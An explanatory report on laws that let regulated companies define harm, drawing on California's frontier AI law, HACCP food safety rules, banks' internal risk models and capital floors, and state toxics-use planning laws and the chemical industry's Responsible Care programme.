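# Letting regulated companies define harm: cases from banking, aviation, online platforms and AI

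## What a law can leave for the company to define

Many laws require companies to assess the harm their products may do and to limit it. Some also fix what counts as harm and how much is too much, as a speed limit does. Others leave some of these decisions to the company. Banks calculate how risky their own loans are, aircraft makers classify the hazards in their own designs, and online platforms assess the dangers of their own services. A delegated definition is a legal arrangement in which the regulated company decides some part of what counts as harm.

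A recent example from AI is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. Developers with revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic harm and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists what the framework must contain, including how the developer "defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk". So the statute names the kinds of catastrophe, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, and the developer defines the thresholds for judging whether its own model poses such a risk.

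Assessing whether a model could cause a catastrophe sounds like one task. It contains four decisions, and a law can keep each of them or hand it over:

- the list: which harms count;
- the measure: how to test for them or quantify them;
- the threshold: how much is too much;
- the finding: whether this particular product is over the line.

Professional risk managers divide the work in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standards in separating three steps: identifying risks, analyzing them, and evaluating the results against criteria. Under those standards, a company sets the criteria during planning, before any testing. Committing to a threshold in advance makes it harder for the company to adjust it to fit the results.

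### A worked example

A hypothetical statute forbids developers to release any model that scores above the developer's own published threshold for dangerous biological ability. One developer writes 100 test tasks, each a step needed to make a weapon, and its model passes 30. Releasing the model is illegal if the developer set its threshold at 20% and legal if it set it at 50%, though the law and the danger are the same.

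Writing the 50% threshold into the statute does little to limit a developer that can decide how many attempts its model gets at each task. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing any task on a single attempt, and attempts are independent. Given two attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which is above the threshold. Given ten attempts, it is 97%. Real models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so their pass rates would rise less, but they would still rise.

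The other two decisions can make the law ineffective just as easily. A developer that leaves biology off its list never runs the test. A developer that sees a score of 52% may still conclude that its model is below the threshold because some of the tasks had leaked into the training data and inflated the result, and it could be right.

### Why legislators hand decisions over

A law may leave definitions to the company partly because legislators seldom know a factory as well as the people who run it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the point at which government steps in. Government can dictate equipment and methods, cap the resulting harm, or require the company to study its own hazards, plan for them and manage them. Under the last approach, which they called management-based regulation, government does not set the result the company must reach.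 They argued that it fits best where officials cannot cheaply measure the harm and where companies differ too much for a single method to suit them all.

American food safety rules let companies define much of the list of hazards, the measure and the threshold. Since the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants have had to run a Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) system. Each plant identifies its own hazards, picks the points in its process where it can control them, sets the limit at each point, and chooses how and how often to check. Inspectors can review the plan but need not approve it in advance, and a plant that ships contaminated food still breaks the law. When the US Food and Drug Administration extended the system to fruit juice, it justified this latitude by observing that "no two processors use the same source of incoming materials".

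Technology also changes faster than regulators can write rules. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, an article on controlling corporate crime, gives the example of a newly discovered industrial carcinogen. A rule for every industry takes years, because each industry raises its own objections and some firms argue that the rule will ruin them. If each company had to write its own rule at once, the willing ones would have better protections in place while the regulator argued with the rest. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply similar reasoning to AI, arguing that the systems vary so much in design and use, and change so fast, that nobody could write fixed rules for all of them in advance. They accept fixed rules for well-understood cases, such as what a chatbot should do when a user asks for instructions on self-harm.

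Sometimes officials cannot agree on a rule. Braithwaite describes Australian meatworks where the health authorities wanted the floors washed regularly, while the safety authorities wanted them dry because the workers were carrying knives. The stalemate helped neither consumers nor workers. He suggested that each plant write its own floor rule in consultation with its employees, since letting a company propose a solution takes less political will than forcing two agencies to agree. Legislators who cannot agree can also write a vague law. Most countries' accounting laws required "true and fair" accounts, and a company in court could always find an eminent accountant to say that its books were true and fair.

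Braithwaite's remedy was enforced self-regulation, in which government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and citizens' groups can comment. The company's own inspectors do most of the enforcing, officials audit those inspectors, and breaking the company's rules is an offence. This goes further than management-based regulation, under which official approval of the plan is optional. Parts of the scheme already existed in American coal mining, where companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) reports that after a roof fall killed a miner, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence for departing from such a plan.

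Companies know their own machinery, which is a good reason to let them choose methods and perhaps measures, but a much weaker reason to let them choose thresholds. How many sick customers are too many is a question about values, and a plant manager has no special knowledge of the answer. Coglianese and Lazer set that question aside by taking the public goal as given. Braithwaite addressed it for coal mines, where he thought the maximum level of coal dust should be national and non-negotiable, and that any mine unable to meet it should close.

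Braithwaite took a reasonable argument against uniform limits from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. As a uniform limit gets stricter, more firms decide that paying the occasional penalty is cheaper than complying, so past some point a stricter limit can produce more harm. Setting stricter limits for companies that can comply more cheaply could protect people better than any single number. This argument supports a regulator who demands more from the firms that can do more, but it doesn't justify a firm picking a lenient limit for itself.

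### Why a company's definition may suit the company

A self-serving definition lowers the company's burden without lowering the harm. The most obvious motive for writing one is cost, and Coglianese and Lazer use a small calculation to show that cost can influence a company even before it lists its hazards. In their example, studying its own operations gives a company a one-in-ten chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, and the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the study uncovers a hazard the regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the company does better by not looking. The hazard then never gets onto the list, even though nobody has lied or altered a number.

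Competition adds to the pressure, usually when a company decides whether a particular case meets the standard. Ayres and Braithwaite describe drug companies where a product is in short supply, big customers are threatening to buy elsewhere, and the marketing manager presses the quality control manager to pass a batch that is almost acceptable. Some firms responded by letting only the chief executive overrule quality control, and only in writing, reasoning that few chief executives would sign for a dangerous batch for so small a gain.

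The company also controls the evidence. The expertise that makes it the best judge of its hazards also makes it best placed to hide them, as Coglianese and Lazer point out. Early American experience with HACCP gave reason for concern. Inspectors visited fish processors about once a year, and about half the time the production line they had chosen was not running, so they read the paperwork. When the US Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. The most common was an incomplete analysis of the plant's own hazards, found in 42 of the 44. The 47 plants were under 1% of the total, and a gap in a hazard analysis may come from ignorance as easily as from an intent to hide something.

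Companies do not always aim low. Braithwaite's research in some fifty large companies convinced him that their internal rules covered far more hazards than government regulations did. One drug company scrapped a slightly overstrength batch, which the regulator would probably never have noticed, to make a point to its staff. Companies also lose customers when their products hurt people, at least if the customers can trace the harm, though with food poisoning they often cannot. Braithwaite admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies would write rules to evade the spirit of the law, though he suspected that they were at least as good at evading complicated government rules. He thought only evidence could settle the question.

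### Safeguards

Seven safeguards recur in laws of this kind.

- Floor: the regulator fixes a minimum, and the company's own figure cannot go below it.
- Backstop power: the regulator can reject the companies' rules and impose its own.
- Regulator-run comparison tests: the regulator gives several companies the same case and compares their answers.
- Outside evaluators: people who do not work for the company check its tests or its conclusions.
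- Publication: the company has to let the public read its definitions.
- A duty to follow one's own rules: a company that breaks its own rule breaks the law.
- Liability: the company or its managers pay when harm follows.

The safeguards a law can place on company-defined harm address different problems. If the law sets a minimum standard for the threshold, the company can still choose how to measure harm, as the arithmetic on repeated attempts shows. A duty to follow its own rules could backfire without other safeguards, because a company could avoid violations by promising little. Outside evaluators help less if the company pays them, since, as Coglianese and Lazer warn, they then have a reason to please it. A backstop is strongest when the regulator writes strict substitute rules before any negotiation begins. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the company then has to justify every departure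 from those rules, and the people they protect do not have to fight for each rule.

### What would show that outcomes differed

A company's motive to bend a definition doesn't prove that it did so, or that a regulator would have written a better one. Three kinds of comparison can provide evidence.

The most direct test of a company's method is to apply it and the regulator's rule to the same loan or aircraft part and compare the results. A gap does not by itself show that the company is wrong, because the regulator's rule may be the cruder of the two. But if the company's method nearly always gives the cheaper answer, and losses later exceed what it predicted, the case against that method becomes strong.

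A researcher can also compare similar companies under different rules, such as matched factories in states with and without a particular law. The choice of comparison states matters a great deal. Massachusetts credited its pollution-planning law with a drop in toxic emissions larger than the national average, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states also did better than the average without a comparable law.

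The weakest of the three is a before-and-after change, because other things change too. After HACCP began, the share of meat samples with *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and recorded illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But the department had also set its own *Salmonella* limits alongside the plants' plans, so the improvement reflects both the plants' limits and the regulator's. The older system had relied on inspectors looking at carcasses and smelling them, so improving on it does not show whether the plants chose better limits than a regulator would have. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can bring environmental gains, but probably not large or reliable enough ones to be society's main approach.

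AI offers few comparisons so far, because the legal duties are new and catastrophes are too rare to count before and after a law. Comparing a company's judgment of a model with a regulator's requires the regulator to have its own measure, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on which to base one. Older industries have longer records. Some American states passed pollution-planning laws and others did not, and crash investigators have reconstructed how Boeing classified a hazard. Banking comes closest to a controlled test, because regulators have a standard formula for the riskiness of a loan and many banks have calculated their own figure for the same loan.

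## Banks that calculate their own risk

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money. If it lends 100 million, it might raise 92 million from depositors and bondholders and 8 million from its own shareholders. The shareholders' part is called capital, and it absorbs losses first. If borrowers fail to repay 5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay 10 million, the capital runs out and someone else, often the taxpayer, has to cover the other 2 million.

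Shareholders usually prefer the bank to hold less capital because this raises their return. If the loans earn 1 million a year after costs, the return is 12.5% on 8 million of capital and about 31% on 3.2 million. Most depositors don't object to the bank holding less capital, because the state insures their deposits. So governments set a minimum amount of capital.

The minimum capital a bank must hold depends on how risky its loans are. The bank multiplies each loan by a percentage called a risk weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must hold capital worth at least 8% of that total. At a risk weight of 100%, 100 million of loans needs 8 million of capital. At 40%, the same loans count as 40 million and need 3.2 million. Some long-term debt also counts toward the 8%. National rules add buffers on top. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically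 important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) puts the average total requirement for the world's largest banks at between almost 12% and almost 17% of risk-weighted assets, depending on the country.

### Who sets the risk weight

The 8% comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies whose standards governments write into national law. Its first agreement, in 1988, gave every asset one of five risk weights between 0% and 100%, and ordinary company loans got 100%. A loan to a financially weak builder therefore needed as much capital as a loan to a solid manufacturer, but it earned more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the builder.

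Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose between two methods. Under the standardised approach, regulators still set the weights, at 100% for an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the risk itself and puts its estimate into a formula that regulators wrote. The main estimate is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within the next year. In the "foundation" version, the bank estimates only this probability and regulators set the other inputs. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates the loss given default (the share of the loan it would lose), the amount the borrower will owe at default, and the loan's maturity.

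Regulators therefore set the list of harms and the threshold, but let banks do part of the measuring. No bank can decide that a 6% capital ratio is enough. But the measure directly affects how much capital a bank needs, so small changes in it matter. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives the example of a German borrower with a default probability of 0.38%, the median in its data. Under the foundation approach, the bank needs 5.2 of capital for every 100 it lends to that borrower without collateral. If the estimated probability were 0.54%, it would need 6.1. A bank with 500 such borrowers would expect about two defaults a year on the first estimate and about three on the second, so it would need many years of records to tell which was right.

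### German companies under both rules

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans to study what happened when banks could choose to use their own risk models. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied to do so, and they held about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, which took years. In the meantime, a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standardised approach. It reported default probabilities for both, but only those for loans under its own models affected how much capital it had to hold.

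Many companies borrow from two banks at once, and a company's chance of defaulting doesn't depend on which bank estimates it. For the same company in the same year, banks reported a default probability 22% to 29% lower when the estimate helped determine how much capital they had to hold. For the median borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The low estimates were also wrong, as more borrowers defaulted in every year from 2008 to 2012 than the banks' approved models had predicted. The same banks' estimates for their loans under the standardised approach roughly matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards, so the errors probably weren't just the result of using past data to predict defaults in a recession. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, though Behn and colleagues could calculate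 interest rates for only a small part of the sample. The lenders seem to have known about the risk and left it out of their estimates.

Banks understated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest, where the regulators' formula is steepest and a given cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues sorted 237,985 loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default. In the safest group, the banks' average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. The table shows the capital required for every 100 lent without collateral. The first two capital columns come from Behn and colleagues, and the last shows what a flat 100% risk weight would require.

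| Default probability the bank reported | Capital using the bank's estimate | Capital using actual defaults | Capital at a flat 100% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 1.9 | 6.1 | 8 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 6.7 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Above 1.1% | 13.5 | 14.3 | 8 |

Using actual default rates would have raised required capital across the whole sample by €34.7 billion, or 76%, so the banks' figures were much too low. The regulator's flat weight did better in the first three groups, but in the fourth it would have left a bank with little more than half the capital its loans needed. The banks' models put the four groups in the right order, which a flat weight can't do.

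Behn and colleagues found that estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach. But by 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. A rating depends partly on judgment, such as how good the borrower's managers are, and staff may have stopped recording bad news that would raise the bank's capital requirement. Even a model that a supervisor has approved can underestimate risk if the bank's inputs are too optimistic. The gap between capital and losses was wider under the advanced approach, where the bank had more to estimate.

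### Several banks, one borrower

American regulators collect banks' risk estimates on syndicated loans, which several banks share. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these records to compare 15 large banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimates were from the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's default probabilities averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above.

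Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the probability that a loan would default. A bank whose ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower gave estimates that were 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with an estimate of 0.7% for the typical loan. The average estimates of the best and worst capitalised banks differed by as much as one percentage point.

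Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations for why banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern persisted within a single bank as its own capital rose and fell, so it doesn't seem to arise just because bolder banks hold less capital and see less risk. It was also at least as strong among the banks that lead a loan, which have less choice about taking part. That counts against the idea that weak banks simply join only the loans they feel good about. The pattern was weaker for borrowers with publicly traded shares, whose finances outsiders can check. The risk estimates of low-capital banks also did a poorer job of explaining the interest they charged, so these banks seem to have priced loans using information that was missing from their reported figures.

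This is decent evidence of a self-serving definition, with two weaknesses. The benchmark is other banks' estimates, which may be wrong, so the comparison shows which banks gave lower estimates but not which were mistaken. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital. Firestone and Rezende's *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013) compared nine large American banks' ratings of shared loans and also found wide disagreement, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Probably most of the spread between banks is noise, and the weakly capitalised ones tend to give estimates that favour themselves.

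### Tests on identical portfolios

Supervisors can also compare banks' estimates themselves. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 large international banks estimated the risk of a common set of borrowers. Because the borrowers were the same, the differences had to come from the banks' models or from how national supervisors treated them. The banks largely agreed on how the borrowers ranked by risk, but disagreed about the level of risk by enough to move an outlier bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. Most of the borrowers were of a kind that rarely defaults, so the banks had few past defaults to learn from, and some honest disagreement was inevitable. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) extended the work to retail and small-business loans, with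 data from 35 banks.

The Basel Committee ran a parallel test on trading, in which 15 banks calculated the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios. The Committee (2013) traced most of the variation that came from the models to a few modelling choices, and noted that some variation should be expected because its own standards allow some flexibility. In a second round, banks usually disagreed more as the positions became more complex. The Committee also warned that hypothetical portfolios show only how far banks could differ, since the banks don't hold them.

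These tests have become routine in Europe. In June 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, published results from the 2025 rounds, covering loans in EBA (2026) and trading in *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026). Regulators have no established equivalent for AI companies' thresholds.

A comparison test is good at catching one bank that is out of line with the others, but it won't catch an industry whose estimates are all too low. It can even make industry-wide underestimates more likely. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank that knows the regulator will compare it with its peers may report what it expects them to report.

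### Trading losses

Estimates of trading risk are easier to check because the losses arrive within days. Each bank reports its value at risk, usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the rules in force for most of the 2000s and early 2010s, it then held capital equal to this figure, calculated over ten days, times a multiplier of at least three. Supervisors counted exceptions, the days on which losses exceeded the reported figure. The multiplier stayed at three for up to four exceptions a year, then rose in steps to four at ten exceptions.

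Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from some of the largest American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's model is accurate, its trading losses should exceed its 99% value-at-risk estimate on 1% of trading days, or about 0.63 times in a 63-day quarter. These exceptions averaged 0.54 per quarter over the whole sample, but 0.09 in the calm years before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

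Markets were volatile in those years and no bank's model did well, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, allowing for each bank's usual record. A bank whose equity fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed reliable figures.

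The crisis might have caused a bank's models to fail and also reduced its capital, without the bank intending either. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the threshold of five exceptions, where the tougher regime begins. Banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A model's quality is unlikely to change abruptly at that threshold, but incentives do, because a bank that has already crossed it has less to lose from another exception.

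The penalty was also small. A bank that reports half its true risk and gets the maximum multiplier holds 0.5 × 4 = 2 units of capital, while an honest bank holds 1 × 3 = 3, so the multiplier alone would not deter underreporting. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, the underreporting bank would have about 30 exceptions a year, and its supervisor would presumably do more than adjust the multiplier. The penalty also comes later than the saving, and a bank short of capital may be very willing to accept a penalty next year in return for relief now.

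### The case for letting banks calculate

The case for models is that crude weights are also wrong, in ways that banks can exploit. Under the flat weight in the German table, a bank could fill its books with loans from the riskiest group and hold 8 of capital where it needed about 14. A bank's own records also contain much information that no regulator's table can capture. In a speech reported in Banking Day's *Basel Committee moves to reduce variability in measurement of risk-weighted assets*, Stefan Ingves, who chaired the Basel Committee, argued that real differences in risk drive "the lion's share" of differences in capital requirements, as they should. But he called the variation due to banks' own practices "uncomfortably wide".

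Some variation between banks' estimates is legitimate. One bank may be better than another at recovering money from a failed borrower, and its loss given default should then be lower. This doesn't justify differences in the probability of default, which depends on the borrower. Uniform estimates are also risky, because banks that all use the same model will make the same mistakes at the same time. Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity*, a European Central Bank working paper, mention concerns about both this groupthink and manipulation. They also caution that much of the research critical of internal models uses data from before the Basel III reforms.

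### Inspections and back-testing

Before a European bank can use a new model, or make a material change to an old one, inspectors visit the bank and review the model. They list the model's deficiencies and rank them by severity. If they think the model understates risk, the European Central Bank can impose a limitation, for instance by ordering the bank to multiply its default probabilities by some factor until it fixes the problem. Beyer and Kund counted 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended this way. The worst problems mostly concerned how the banks handled their data.

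A cautious bank can avoid a limitation by adding its own margin of conservatism, an extra amount on top of its best estimate to cover flaws in the data or the method. If a bank leaves the margin out, inspectors add it. The limitations forced banks to hold tens of billions of euros of additional capital. Over the same period, the central bank's fines for all offences totalled €44.3 million. Supervision therefore raised capital substantially, but mostly to the level banks should have held already, so a bank that underestimates its risk and gets caught is not much worse off than one that was careful from the start.

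The other check is back-testing, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a bank puts 1,000 borrowers in a grade with a 1% default probability, about ten should default each year if the estimate is right. If defaults are independent, 16 or more would happen by chance in slightly less than one year in 20, so 16 defaults would be a reason to suspect the estimate. But companies tend to fail together in a recession, which makes 16 defaults less surprising. Making the test stricter would catch more bad models but also reject more good ones.

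Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on EU banks for 2017 to 2024 in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*. On average the banks' estimated default probabilities were 1.5 times the actual default rate, so they overestimated defaults, the reverse of the German result. For loans to small and medium-sized companies, the simple test flagged estimates as too low on 16.7% of lending, and a version that allows for defaults clustering flagged about 3%. Correcting the low estimates would lower the banks' core capital ratios by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

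This is the best evidence that the safeguards now work, and Casellina and colleagues attribute the improvement to better data and larger margins of conservatism. But it is less conclusive than it looks. Regulators want estimates that reflect the long-run average, so estimates should exceed defaults in good years, and the comparison with Germany is between a crisis and a calmer period. The capital calculation covers one class of loan and only the probability of default. Banks also varied widely around the average, with estimates ranging from about half the actual default rate to about seven times it, and caution at one bank doesn't protect depositors at another.

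### The output floor

Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, added a limit that doesn't depend on anyone judging the models. This limit, called the output floor, prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give (Basel Committee, 2020). If it applied to a single loan, the 100 million loan from the start of this section would count as at least 72.5 million and need at least 5.8 million of capital, however low the bank's model put the risk.

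The real floor applies to the bank's total. Suppose a bank has 100 million of loans that its model weights at 40% and another 100 million at 110%, and that the standardised weight for both is 100%. The model total is 150 million and the floor is 145 million, so the floor has no effect, and the first set of loans still needs only 3.2 million of capital. A bank can therefore estimate some loans very low if its other estimates are high enough. Where the floor does bind, the crude standardised weights determine the capital requirement. Lowering an estimate further does not reduce the capital requirement, and the bank again prefers the riskier of two loans with the same weight.

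Basel III also includes a leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold capital against their exposures without weighting them by risk. Baudino and colleagues recalculated the largest banks' risk weights using similar approaches and found that risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, then varied less between banks. This suggests that some apparent differences in risk between banks come from the choice of method.

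Countries adopt their own versions of the Basel standards, and *The Tower of Basel III*, a comparison by the consultancy Grant Thornton, describes international banks having to comply with several at once. In the EU, the output floor took effect in January 2025 at 50%. It is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU law lets banks calculate the floor using a 65% weight instead of 100% for companies without a credit rating, if the bank's own model puts their default probability at 0.5% or less. So for those loans, the bank's own estimate helps to set the floor. The British regulator has scheduled its version to start in January 2027, so British banks do not yet face an output floor.

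The largest American banks have faced a stricter rule for about a decade. They have to calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and standardised weights and meet the minimum on both, which works like a floor of 100%. Federal agencies proposed changes to the capital rules for banks of all sizes on March 19, 2026, according to a note by the law firm Simpson Thacher on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog.

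## Chemical plants that set their own pollution goals

Many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukemia cases there in the early 1980s. By the end of the decade, an activist group called MassPIRG looked likely to win a state law banning or phasing out a broad range of toxic chemicals. Companies negotiated with the group to avoid the bans, and in 1989 the legislature unanimously passed the result, the Toxics Use Reduction Act. According to Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* (2006), the Act requires companies to study their toxic chemicals and plan how to use less of them. Companies choose their own goals and don't have to meet them or follow their plans. Fourteen states had such laws.

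Plants in states with planning laws cut their pollution more than similar plants elsewhere, even though a duty to plan sounds much weaker than the capital rules for banks.

### What goes into a plan

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Chapter 21I*, the state lists the chemicals covered and sets the amounts that bring a plant under the law. *Section 11* requires the company to write a plan stating its current and expected use and emissions of listed chemicals in each part of the plant that uses them. The company also evaluates technologies, procedures and training that could reduce use and emissions, then lists the changes it will make, with a schedule and the expected costs and savings. Six months before the plan is due, the company must tell its employees about it and ask for their suggestions.

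A certified planner must confirm that the plan meets the state's criteria. Planners qualify under *Section 12* by taking a course and passing an exam, or by having two years of similar work experience. They certify the quality of the analysis, so a thorough plan with a weak goal can pass. A plan may even conclude that nothing is worth doing, since MassDEP, the state's environmental regulator, asks in its guidance for the methods, "if any", that the company intends to adopt.

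The plan stays at the plant, where officials can ask to see it. The company sends the state a summary and annual reports on its chemicals. It also pays a fee that funds training, grants and technical help, according to *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*, an overview by TURI, the institute that the Act set up.

### Why planning might work without a target

Companies don't look for savings unless they expect the search to pay. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a study has a one-in-ten chance of finding a $1 million improvement, so it is worth $100,000 on average, and a sensible manager would skip it if it cost $120,000. If the law makes ten companies do the study anyway, one of them will typically find the improvement and want to adopt it. Coglianese and Nash give this as a main reason why such laws might have any effect. Together the ten companies lose $200,000, so the law is worthwhile only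 if the public gains at least that much from the lower pollution.

It may help that the Massachusetts Act doesn't require companies to follow their plans. As the same example showed, a company has reason not to study itself if the regulator will make it fix whatever it finds. Under this law, a manager can look for problems without risking a large bill. The plant also has little reason to distort the analysis, because its legal duties are the same whatever goal it writes down. A German bank, by contrast, needed less capital if it reported a lower default probability.

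The weakness of letting plants set their own pollution goals is that companies will mostly adopt the changes that pay for themselves. Many participants in a workshop that Coglianese and Nash organized thought the biggest environmental improvements need large capital investments, and they doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make those investments. Companies can also write plans without seriously trying to cut pollution.

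### The Toxics Release Inventory

Researchers could test these laws using data from a separate federal requirement. Since 1987, American manufacturing plants have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants with at least ten full-time employees must report a listed chemical if they make or process 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The inventory began with about 300 chemicals and now has more than 600. It doesn't limit releases, but some managers were shocked to find their company among the top polluters and began to set goals and monitor progress.

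The inventory applies the same measures to every plant. A plant may define success however it likes in its own plan, but it can't choose which chemicals the inventory covers or report in units that make its results look better.

### Plants in states with and without planning laws

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the inventory to follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that adopted planning laws in the 1990s. Toxic releases were falling across the country, so a fall in Massachusetts would be weak evidence that its law worked. Bennear therefore tested whether releases fell more at plants under planning laws than at other plants. If releases fall from 200,000 pounds to 100,000 at a plant in a planning state and from 240,000 to 200,000 at a similar plant elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law is the difference between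 the two falls, or 60,000 pounds.

Coglianese and Nash found that plants under planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. These plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, as the plans are meant to encourage, for example by changing a process so that it creates less waste.

The main doubt is whether the states with and without planning laws were comparable. Speir, in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book that includes Bennear's research, points out that the planning states had lower releases before their laws took effect. Speir thinks this undermines the claim that the laws caused the decline. Comparing changes instead of levels solves part of the problem, because a plant that was always cleaner then doesn't count as evidence that the law worked. But a state with strong environmental activists may pass a planning law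 and also press its factories in other ways, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the law from those of the other pressure.

In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) reached a similar result for a wider group of state programmes, which included technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and separated out chemicals already covered by other rules, because those regulated under the Clean Air Act make up about half of reported releases by weight. The state programmes cut the average plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%. Useful ideas also spread to plants in the same industry in other states. If ideas from the plans spread in the same way, Bennear's comparison plants also benefited, and the true effect of the plans is larger than Bennear's estimate.

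Neither study compares company goals with limits set by a regulator. The alternative in both was no state programme, so they can show at most that planning was better than not planning. Some evidence suggests that limits do more. Speir describes a study by Robert Kagan of 14 pulp mills in several countries, in which mills with the most committed managers had a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills that complied reluctantly. Management mattered a great deal, but the industry's largest gains over time came when governments tightened their standards.

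### Responsible Care, the industry's own programme

In October 1989, the year Massachusetts passed its Act, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the American industry's own programme, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones.

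The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could satisfy it by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

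Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside checked it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors can punish one another.

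### Members and non-members

King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 chemical plants, using inventory data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the size of spill that requires an emergency response. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

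Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to be members. This fits the theory that a membership badge is most useful to companies with something to hide, although the dirtiest companies may also have had the most to learn. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about two for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing outside attention to companies that hadn't joined.

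The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is weak. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members' improvement and the rest of the industry's was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't speed up improvement, at least on toxic emissions. Members may have done better on other things the codes cover, such as preventing accidents.

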